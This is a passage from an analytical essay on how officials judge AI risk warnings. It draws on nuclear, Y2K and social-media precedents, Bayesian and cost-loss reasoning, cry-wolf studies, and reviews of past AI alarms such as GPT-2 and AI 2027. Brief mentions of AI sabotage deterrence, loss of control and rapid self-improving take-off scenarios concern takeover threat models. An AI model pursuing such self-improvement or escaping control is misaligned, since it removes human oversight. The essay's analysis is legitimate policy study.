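| Assess the stakes | National survival | Interrupted services and a large repair bill | Gradual harm to users and to public life |
| Suggest a response | Keep the model secret, control the chips, negotiate with rivals | Inspect the utilities, repair their systems, prepare backups | Regulate the company and make it pay for damage |
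| Predict success | Partial, because more states will acquire the capability in time | Good, if the money arrives early enough | Poor once hundreds of millions of people use the product |
| Judge morality | Release would arm an enemy, but secrecy may protect one country's monopoly | Ministers have a plain duty to keep services running | The company profits while others bear the harm, but rules may restrict speech |
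| Warn of dangers | A rival gets there first | Ministers overspend and look foolish afterwards | Ministers wait too long and lose control |

The culprit differs in each column. An official with nuclear weapons in mind looks for a hostile government and thinks about treaties and export controls, which take years to arrange. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. So an eight-week delay would hardly seem worth a quarrel with the developer. But the attackers may be criminals, who aren't bound by treaties.

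The year 2000 bug had no culprit, so the official who recalls it thinks of engineers and budgets. This reading is the most favourable to the laboratory's request, because the utilities can use the eight weeks for repairs. But an official who expects AI to have a single deadline, as the bug did, may close the programme after the first repairs, even though the next model could find faults that this one missed.

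An official who remembers social media blames the company and sees regulation as the remedy, usually after researchers have documented harm for years and legislators have argued about it for several more. Vermeer, comparing AI with the internet, describes the difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and change is difficult by the time the effects are clear. Waiting for evidence would be a serious mistake if attackers could shut down a water supply in a night.

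Officials can use different precedents for different tasks, as Johnson did with Munich and Korea. A minister might judge the stakes by comparison with war but model the response on the year 2000 bug, and pay for urgent repairs because the damage could be so great. That may be better than taking every lesson from one precedent, but officials must defend each comparison separately. *Another Munich crisis*, a Strategist commentary (2025) on the war in Ukraine, illustrates this with critics who compare concessions to Russia with Munich. They assume, among other things, that Russia's nuclear weapons, which Nazi Germany lacked, make no difference to the comparison. They may be right, but that assumption is much harder to defend than the bare statement that Ukraine is another Munich. Similarly, the advice to keep the model secret assumes that rivals could not soon build one like it.

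### The precedents that AI researchers have studied

Officials can choose from many comparisons for AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 in a 2023 survey of AI metaphors and analogies, including fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. He wanted to show that the choice of comparison has consequences for law and policy. Hatz's 2025 review examined what researchers had learned from just one of these comparisons, nuclear technology.

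Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, using pairs of terms such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence", then checked the reference lists. Included works had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicit lessons from the nuclear domain. The 43 works that qualified fall into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries.

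The groups draw on different parts of nuclear history, so "the nuclear analogy" is several precedents. The first group studies the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the first plans for international control. The second adapts deterrence to AI. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. The third group often starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency and stresses its limits. The fourth studies nuclear power stations, and some of its researchers would require AI developers to show in advance that their risks fall below a set threshold.

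An official who remembers reactor licensing would therefore fill in the first column of the table quite differently, with a hazardous industry as the situation and, as the response, a requirement that the developer prove the model is safe before releasing it. This response is closer to what the laboratory wants than anything an arms race would suggest. Hatz also found that earlier works tended to concentrate on the 1940s and more recent ones on treaties and regulation, and she suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

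The review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear precedent, but weak evidence of whether officials who use it make better decisions. It includes many criticisms of particular ideas borrowed from nuclear history, especially an atomic energy agency for AI. But Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Almost everyone in the sample had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying.

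Vermeer's comparison for RAND, a US research organisation, is more useful for choosing between precedents. Vermeer picked technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance, and compared them on four characteristics: serious safety or security risks, both civilian and military uses, high barriers to entry, and physical assets that governments can control. Only nuclear technology had all four. The internet lacked serious risks at first, and its barriers to entry fell over time. Encryption had serious risks and both civilian and military uses, but it lacked high barriers to entry and controllable physical assets. Genetic engineering in the 1970s had serious risks and controllable materials.

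The encryption case shows what can happen when officials apply the wrong model, in this case by trying to control software as though it were a weapon. From the 1970s the US National Security Agency feared that the spread of strong encryption abroad would hinder its spying. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Determined users obtained strong encryption anyway, American software companies lost business to foreign competitors, and the weakened versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding in 2023.

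A minister can use Vermeer's characteristics to choose a precedent by asking the laboratory about its model. If only a few companies could build such a model, using chips that governments can track, some of the nuclear methods may work. If the laboratory intends to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), anyone with suitable computers can copy it, and the encryption case is the better guide. The answers could change within a year or two as the cost of building a model with the same abilities falls.

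### The objection that AI is too different

Many critics reject such comparisons altogether. Hatz also lists as differences the large role of private companies in AI research, the speed and uncertainty of progress, and the disagreement about how great the risks are. The last may matter most to officials. Vermeer notes that people could describe a nuclear war in concrete detail and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while accounts of an AI catastrophe were much vaguer when he wrote in 2024. Governments accepted burdensome nuclear controls partly because they agreed about the danger, and officials who model AI controls on them cannot assume the same agreement about AI.

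Institutions also arise from conditions that are difficult to copy. In the abstract of the talk *Back to the future* (Oxford Martin School, 2025), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that each international body reflects the political opportunities and constraints governments faced when they created it. She also says that people who worry about an AI arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while those who worry about uncertainty prefer a scientific panel like the one on climate change. If she is right, people sometimes choose a precedent to fit a worry they already have.

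Hatz replies that a poorly matched precedent can still offer lessons, especially through its failures. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that an AI developer should not plan to rely on secrecy and leave its safety work until the last moment, because rivals would probably be close behind.

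Policymakers can learn from a policy that failed, or that would fail if transferred, but only if they know which feature caused the failure. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Two works reviewed by Hatz explain the failure differently. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so they advise against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe give several causes, including the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, domestic political manoeuvres and too much secrecy, and they warn that secrecy could damage cooperation on AI too. The plan was put forward only once, so nobody can test which change to its terms would have saved it. Two advisers who both cite the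 Baruch Plan may therefore give a minister different recommendations, and the minister would have to ask each of them why they think it failed.

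## What false alarms do to belief in the next warning

The Baruch Plan was a single case, but the source of a new warning has often warned before, and only some of those warnings came true. The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is a fall in people's belief in warnings, or in their response to them, after false alarms. Some loss of trust is reasonable, so to judge an official who shows the effect, we need to know how much trust should fall.

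### How likely a warning is to be true

Take the laboratory that asked ministers to delay an AI model because it could break into the software of water utilities. The chance that its warning is true depends on three numbers:

- p, the prior probability, is the share of new models that would cause such harm if released on time;
- h, the hit rate, is the chance that the laboratory warns when a model is dangerous;
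- f, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that it warns when a model is harmless.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a warning is true is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 2 per cent of new models are dangerous (p = 0.02), and a laboratory warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones (h = 0.9) and 10 per cent of the harmless ones (f = 0.1). Of 1,000 new models, 20 are dangerous and the laboratory warns about 18 of them. It also warns about 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 116 warnings, about 15.5 per cent, are true. If f is 0.3, the false alarms rise to 294, and only 18 of 312 warnings, about 5.8 per cent, are true. The laboratory catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models in both cases, but most of its warnings are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. These figures are invented, and no AI evaluator has a long enough record for anyone to estimate the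 real ones with confidence.

Whether ministers should act depends on the cost of acting and the loss it would avoid, as well as on the probability of harm. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule, under which acting is justified if the probability of harm exceeds the cost divided by the avoidable loss. If an attack would do a hundred times as much damage as the delay, the threshold is 1 per cent, and both 15.5 and 5.8 per cent are well above it. If the damage would be only ten times the cost, the threshold is 10 per cent, and ministers should act only on the better laboratory's warning, at 15.5 per cent.

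Even the worse laboratory is useful at the 1 per cent threshold. Without a laboratory, the prior probability of 2 per cent would justify delaying every model. When the worse laboratory gives no warning, the probability of harm falls to about 0.3 per cent, which is below the threshold, so ministers need not delay 688 of the 1,000 models.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to the fable. They put the cost of the villagers' response at $60, for six people losing an hour's work at $10 each, and the loss from an attack at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10 per cent, the ratio of the two, and as many as nine in ten of his warnings could have been false without his being at fault. The villagers gave up on him when about two in three had been false.

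### Counting the record correctly

Officials seldom know what share of a source's warnings come true, but they may remember how its past warnings turned out. A simple way to learn from that record is to describe an official's belief about that share, the source's reliability, with a Beta distribution. Beta(2,2) works roughly as though the official had already seen two warnings come true and two turn out false. Its mean is 2/(2+2), or 0.5. Each true warning adds one to the first number, and each false alarm adds one to the second.

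After three false alarms, the belief is Beta(2,5), with a mean of 2/7, or about 0.29. If only one of the three was a false alarm and the other two are unresolved because their dates have not passed, the belief should be Beta(2,3), with a mean of 0.40. An official who counts all three as false alarms would therefore set the mean 0.11 too low. If the measure the source asks for costs a third of the loss it would avoid, that error reverses the decision, because the measure is worth taking at 0.40 but not at 0.29.

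The passage of time is some evidence against an unresolved warning. If someone predicted a harm within five years and four have passed without it, the warning is less likely to come true than it was at the start, and the correct figure is between 0.29 and 0.40. If the warning depended on a condition that has not been met, the passage of time isn't evidence either way.

Officials can also miscount by holding one source's errors against another. Suppose an AI company issued the three false alarms and the new warning comes from a government laboratory with no record. An official who lumps them together as "AI people" starts the laboratory at 0.29 instead of the correct 0.50. Some of the company's record may be relevant if the two share methods, data or a motive to exaggerate. The official could then count each of the company's errors as, say, a third of an error by the laboratory, which gives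 0.40. The right fraction is a matter of judgement, but it should depend on what the two sources share beyond a common subject.

Nobody seems to have measured this second miscount in officials. The nearest evidence concerns the emergency alerts that US authorities send to mobile phones. In *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who receives too many missing-person alerts might switch the alerts off and then miss one about a tornado. This mechanism is plausible, but the effect has not been measured.

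A few warnings that are not followed by the event are also weak evidence about the accuracy of a source that gives low probabilities. If the chance of a wolf really is 5 per cent each time the boy in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* gives his warning, there is about an 86 per cent chance that no wolf appears after any of his first three warnings.

The same holds for yes-or-no warnings about rare dangers. In the example above, three warnings in a row would all be false about 60 per cent of the time if the laboratory's false-alarm rate were 0.1, and about 84 per cent of the time if it were 0.3. An official who thinks the two rates equally likely should, after three false alarms, lower their estimate of the chance that the next warning is true from 10.6 to 9.9 per cent. The fall from 0.50 to 0.29 was much larger because that official had expected half the warnings to come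 true, which is too much to expect of warnings about rare events.

### Laboratory and online experiments

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested the effect of false alarms by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. He described the experiments in a 1984 book, and Nautilus reports that every false alarm reduced the credibility of the warnings. Belief is only one part of receptivity, though, and later researchers have mostly studied what people do when precautions cost money.

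*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which 354 psychology students managed a road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a night that froze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. Most students received advice from a computer. LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting, which changed how often the advice was a false alarm. The fullest account of the experiment is in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

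| Computer advised salting at | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20 per cent | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40 per cent | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who received advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who received none. As false alarms became rarer, trust rose, while compliance rose and then collapsed, perhaps because advice given only when the chance of frost reaches 40 per cent misses most frosts. The students with the most false alarms made worse decisions than the others.

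The effect was modest. Among students who received only advice, raising the trigger from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the chance of freezing did more. At the 20 per cent trigger, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with a best possible $920. The two psychologists called false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Even the most accurate computer was wrong more often than right when it advised salting, so the experiment did not test how people react when a source they trust gives its first false alarm.

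Stated probabilities also had a drawback. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17 per cent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the figure salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. This matters for proposals to put probabilities in AI warnings, because the dangers are often unlikely but still justify precautions.

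Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version the cost was 75 tokens and the loss occurred half the time on average, so it usually made sense to take the risk. A forecast was valuable when it indicated that the player should pay instead. In those cases, players paid 88 per cent of the time when the forecast gave the probability of loss, but 62 per cent when it gave only a recommendation.

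As wrong forecasts accumulated, players became less willing to follow forecasts that went against their habit, especially when they got a recommendation without a probability. Their willingness to follow forecasts that agreed with the habit did not fall in the same way. In Bolton and Katok's explanation, people who lose faith in a forecaster go back to what they would have done without one. In a second study, they told players how the recommendation was calculated, but found little sign that this could replace giving the probability.

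*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted online with 2,000 UK residents. Participants faced ten "seasons" of either normal or extreme weather, and extreme weather would wipe out a season's 500 points. Before each season, they saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60 per cent or more, and stated how much they would pay for protection. A third of them received accurate forecasts, a third received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts prone to missing extreme seasons. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast.

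| Average payment offered in season ten | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 330 | 170 |
| Forecasts prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Forecasts prone to missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

False alarms cut the response to a warning by 25 points, or about 0.2 of a standard deviation. Those in the first three seasons mattered about as much as those in the last three, while missed alarms mattered more when they were recent. The stated probability generally had a larger effect than either kind of error, and people with a history of false alarms still offered more when that probability was higher.

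The 25-point fall looks small beside the fall of about 80 points expected from a risk-neutral person who started from a Beta(2,2) belief and learned only from outcomes. After nine typical seasons, that person would put the chance that a warning was true at about 0.62 with accurate forecasts and 0.46 with forecasts prone to false alarms. A smaller fall was reasonable, because participants also had the stated probability to go on and could not know at the start how good it was. But these results do not suggest that people overreact to false alarms, and if anything, participants reacted too little.

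### Tornado warnings

Tornadoes provide the best test outside the laboratory because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings and records what follows. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, differs from f in the formula. The better laboratory in the example has an f of 0.1 but a false-alarm ratio of about 84 per cent.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent. The result held when they measured the ratio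 over different areas and periods. The evidence is indirect, though, because they counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, asking people what they had done in 17 weather events, in most cases within a few weeks. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower when the ratio was ten percentage points higher. The response rate was only 11 per cent, and they urged caution about the result.

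Nearly two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action, but the true false alarm ratio did. It is hard to see how people could lose faith in warnings because of false alarms they had not noticed. They may respond to experience without being able to report it, or the counties may differ in some other way that affects both the ratio and people's behaviour.

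Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found little sign of complacency in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted protective action. Residents again thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, as were those who believed alerts were accurate. One possible reason is that people who pay close attention to the weather both notice false alarms and take precautions, but a survey cannot establish whether this is the cause.

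Older research on hurricanes and floods mostly agrees with Lim and colleagues. LeClerc cites a 1991 review of hurricane studies that concluded that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Breznitz studied credibility, Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, and Lim and colleagues asked about protective behaviour. In LeClerc's experiment, trust and compliance moved in opposite directions at the 40 per cent trigger, so two researchers could have reported opposite effects from the same study, depending on which of the two they measured.

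The cost-loss rule suggests another reason. Going down to a basement takes a few minutes and may save one's life, so the threshold for action is very low. A household's belief in the warning could fall from 15.5 to 5.8 per cent and still be far above it. False alarms would then weaken belief without changing behaviour, as in most of the field studies. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues could detect a small effect because their participants chose an amount between 0 and 500, which can reflect a loss of belief too small to change a yes-or-no choice.

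People in experiments also learn the outcome after every warning. The National Weather Service does not tell the public that a warning was false or why, and most people never work out what share of warnings were false. Finally, places with many false alarms differ from other places in wealth, housing and exposure to storms. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning false alarms themselves, so their evidence for a cry-wolf effect is stronger than the tornado evidence, even though participants had only a few pounds or dollars at stake.

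Together, the studies support a small cry-wolf effect where people see the outcomes and precautions are expensive, but not the common belief that a few false alarms make people stop listening to warnings.

### What carries over to officials

Officials get few warnings about any one danger, and those warnings concern large harms and are disputed. Each of these conditions affects how much of the research on false alarms applies to officials.

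Participants in the experiments had 9 to 100 outcomes to learn from, but an official may hear only two or three AI warnings with a definite date in a career. Officials can't judge a source's reliability from so few cases, so how much they trust it will depend largely on what they believed at the start. Mackie advises that people react differently to one false alarm than to a series, and that if they understand why an alarm was false, their response to the next warning will usually not fall. This should apply to officials, who can demand an explanation. When Trainor and colleagues asked members of the public to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, and 35 per cent described a warning without just cause, which some attributed to lying. Officials draw the same distinction when they suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger to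 attract investment.

Lim told Nautilus that the way people respond to tornado alerts in places used to them may not be a good guide to how they would respond to an alarm about something unprecedented, such as a burst dam. In Carnation, Washington, a dam's warning system gave eight false alarms in four years. The first, in July 2020, sounded for more than 40 minutes, and many residents fled. The mayor drove to the evacuation site every time, but eventually nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real, while the director of the senior centre thought the centre had become better prepared. After a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, some people lost trust in the agency that sent it and others resolved to be readier next time. These are anecdotes about equipment and operator errors, but they involve rare alarms with very high stakes, so they are closer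 to an official's situation than nightly frost forecasts are.

High stakes also make it harder to respond. Delaying a model or shutting a data centre is far more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement, and the official may suffer personally for a needless response. Officials therefore need more confidence in a warning before they act, and a modest loss of belief is more likely to stop them. Bolton and Katok's result suggests that an official who stops trusting a source would return to whatever the government was doing before, which for most AI warnings means leaving the developer alone. The usual historical example is Israel in October 1973, whose leaders were slow to mobilise after a costly alert that spring was not followed by an attack.

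Officials who punish false alarms also affect which warnings they receive. Roulston and Smith calculated when a forecaster should warn if people respond less as the share of false warnings rises. In their simplest case, where precautions are cheap and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best policy is to warn only when the chance of harm is above about 58 per cent. The UK Met Office's threshold for early warnings of severe weather was 60 per cent at the time. But holding back helps very little when the danger is rare and the audience is intolerant of false alarms, because such an audience responds only to near-certain forecasts, and these hardly ever occur. An AI researcher who waits for near-certainty to avoid being called an alarmist would usually say nothing.

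The hardest difference to allow for is that people can dispute which earlier AI alarms were false. In LeClerc's task, the road either froze or it didn't. With an AI warning, the developer, its critics and the original source may disagree about what the warning predicted, whether the harm occurred, and whether a response prevented it. An official can't count a warning as a false alarm until that is settled, and some of the people offering to settle it have an interest in the answer.

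## How earlier AI alarms came to be judged overblown

An official who counts a source's false alarms is usually counting reputations, because few people go back to check what the source predicted. Suppose the laboratory had told ministers that, if the developer released its model on time, there was one chance in ten that criminals would use it to cut off a city's water within a year. People could come to remember this as a false alarm by four routes:

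- The warning is false. The developer releases the model, nobody repairs anything, and the year passes without an attack.
- The warning is averted. The utilities repair their software in time, and the criminals try and fail.
- The warning is unresolved. Five months after the release, a newspaper calls it a scare.
- The warning is misremembered. Ministers forget the "one in ten" and recall the laboratory as the people who said the taps would run dry.

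If a laboratory warns a minister about a threat to the water supply and the taps keep running, the minister remembers an alarm and no harm, whether the warning was false or the danger was averted. Only a false warning should count against the laboratory, and then only slightly. When preparation averts a danger, the danger looks afterwards as if it had never been real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. An alarm can come to be judged overblown for several reasons at once, as happened with the year 2000 bug.

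### The year 2000 bug

Early business programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer in 2000 might read the date as 1900. The worry was justified for old payroll and accounting programs. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how people extended it to personal computers and then to the chips inside lifts, safes and barcode readers, which nobody could repair without replacing the equipment. By 1999, forecasts ranged from minor disruption to severe economic damage, and a fringe was storing food to prepare for the end of civilisation.

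Estimates of world spending on Y2K range from about US$300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to Quiggin's upper figure of US$500 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts US spending at about $100 billion. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, though some Medicare payments arrived late, a few credit card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system worked less well for a time, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage.

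The senators judged the Y2K spending necessary. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the scare exaggerated before the date, judged most of the spending wasted. His best evidence is Italy. The Italian body responsible for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A quasi-official British body told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had no more trouble than other countries, and the many small businesses and schools elsewhere that had done nothing also had no more trouble than others.

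Either the Y2K danger was real and repairs removed it, or it was small all along. Australia prepared thoroughly, so it should have had a quiet New Year in either case, and the fact that it did doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Italy prepared less, so its quiet New Year is more informative. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and puts the chance of a quiet New Year in Italy at 20 per cent if the danger was real and 95 per cent if it was small. After Italy's quiet New Year, they should be about 83 per cent confident that the danger was small.

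Defenders of the spending would dispute the 20 per cent chance of a quiet New Year in Italy if the danger was real. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how many repairs other countries made in the last two months of 1999, when they could copy methods the leading countries had worked out. Many also turned their computers' clocks back as a stopgap or switched to manual operation. If these measures raised that chance to 60 per cent, the same person should be only 61 per cent confident that the danger was small. Quiggin answered that nobody could have copied the repairs if the problem lay in vast numbers of individual devices, and that if copying did work, Australia should have waited and copied too.

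Poorer countries are weaker evidence than Italy. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), a defence of the spending, pointed out that these countries depended less on computers and had more practice at coping with breakdowns. Failures abroad may also have gone unreported. The committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found many there. Its chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, said that some people were embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But a country could not have hidden a failed power grid, so the unreported problems were presumably small.

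Much of the disagreement over Y2K disappears when each warning is considered separately. The warning about chips was false. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The failures predicted in old software were at least partly averted. In surveys, more than 70 per cent of companies had met date faults before the New Year and had mostly fixed them without customers noticing. Even Quiggin would have repaired a few critical systems in advance, but he argued that everyone else could have fixed faults as they appeared, as most small businesses ended up doing.

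An official who approved repairs in 1998 was relying on the higher chip estimate, and a quiet New Year does not prove that decision wrong. Quiggin's criticism is strongest for 1999, when governments kept spending even though many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without any critical failure. He attributes this to incentives, because officials who recommended waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while those who recommended full repairs could credit a quiet New Year to their own work. Australian Treasury officials did urge calm, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

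No government seriously evaluated the response to the year 2000 bug afterwards. The Australian government's account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Programmers in large organisations remember a success, the sceptics feel vindicated, and most other people remember "another panic and false alarm". A minister who calls AI the next year 2000 bug could have any of these views in mind.

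### Four AI alarms

The table applies the same questions to four alarms about AI that people now cite as overblown.

| Alarm | What people said | Date given for the harm | What happened | How people cite it now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI held back its full text generator because people might use such systems to deceive or abuse others at scale | None | OpenAI released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI called it "too dangerous to release" | Misremembered |
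| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and executives asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None | The laboratories carried on | Experts predicted a disaster that never came | Unresolved, and misremembered |
| Election fakes, 2023–24 | Experts expected AI-made fakes to flood the 2024 elections | 2024 | Fakes appeared, but nobody has shown that they decided a major election | The deepfake panic | Mostly false |
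| Rapid take-off, judged in August 2025 | Forecasters described AI that would speed up its own development and become superintelligent | About 2027 | GPT-5 disappointed many users, and progress continued | The pessimists were wrong | Unresolved |

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a warning whose stated doubts later accounts dropped. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model, called this an experiment, and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The post did not use the words "too dangerous". The Guardian's headline that day said the system "may be too dangerous to release", which kept some of the doubt. By 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2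 to Claude Mythos* said OpenAI had declared the model "too dangerous to release". Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, used the phrase in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as though it were the title of OpenAI's post, and wrote that the same people had been running a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

OpenAI's staff had partly been thinking about later models. For his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed people involved in the decision. A senior member of OpenAI told him that withholding the model was partly symbolic. The staff wanted researchers to get used to more cautious publication while it still seemed "a big joke", so that they would be ready when it mattered. Few outsiders could have known this. They saw a company withhold a model, and that does not convey uncertainty even if the accompanying text does.

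The critics had a case in 2019 as well. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the research group fast.ai the day after OpenAI announced the model, recorded a largely negative reaction from academics, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Later that year the AI researcher Oren Etzioni questioned the fanfare in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's own findings did not suggest that the full model was much more dangerous than the smaller versions. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of no group that had. Anyone who read OpenAI's warning as a prediction of serious harm from GPT-2 itself can fairly say that the harm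 never came.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the pause letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk, who announced an AI company that July and so gave sceptics a reason to doubt that the letter was sincere. The signatories asked for a six-month pause. They raised the prospect of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but gave no probability or date for any of them. The letter was therefore not refuted when the six months ended uneventfully in September 2023, although people often treat a request for a precaution as a forecast of what will happen without it. Its weakness is that warnings without dates can't be proved wrong, so they can't earn the signatories credit for good judgement.

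The fears about elections concerned a specific year, 2024. In December 2023 Etzioni, the sceptic of 2019, told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. The next month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. After the US election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, taken from a list kept by the magazine WIRED, for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar material would have been cheap to make without AI.

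That second finding also weakens the claim that preparation averted the harm. Regulators banned AI voices in automated calls in February 2024, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for images of the US candidates in the month before the vote. But if a forger could have made much the same fakes with ordinary editing software, refusals by AI companies cannot have prevented much. The study includes only fakes that journalists heard about, which leaves out most of what people send each other privately, and it does not measure the fakes' effect on votes. Still, a flood of fakes should have been visible, so this is the only one of the four alarms that should count mainly as false. That judgment applies to the 2024 elections and the tools available then.

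OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after months of promotion, and many users found it only slightly better than what they had. Two days later David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said the pessimists had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but the leading models had similar scores. He was right about the scores, which bear on the disagreement about whether one developer could pull ahead of the rest.

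But the best-known scenario of that kind, *AI 2027*, put the take-off in 2027, so Sacks was judging it more than a year early. A disappointing model is some evidence that progress is slower than a scenario assumes, and the right response was to measure how much slower. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) did so the following February. It put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which would place the take-off between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had moved an important milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers, back to 2027, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it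 had historically. These forecasters are grading their own work, but on figures that others can check. Safety advocates had feared in 2025 that one poor launch would undo years of persuasion, and officials who accepted Sacks's reading would have been badly placed to understand the following year.

### Whether safety advocates cried wolf

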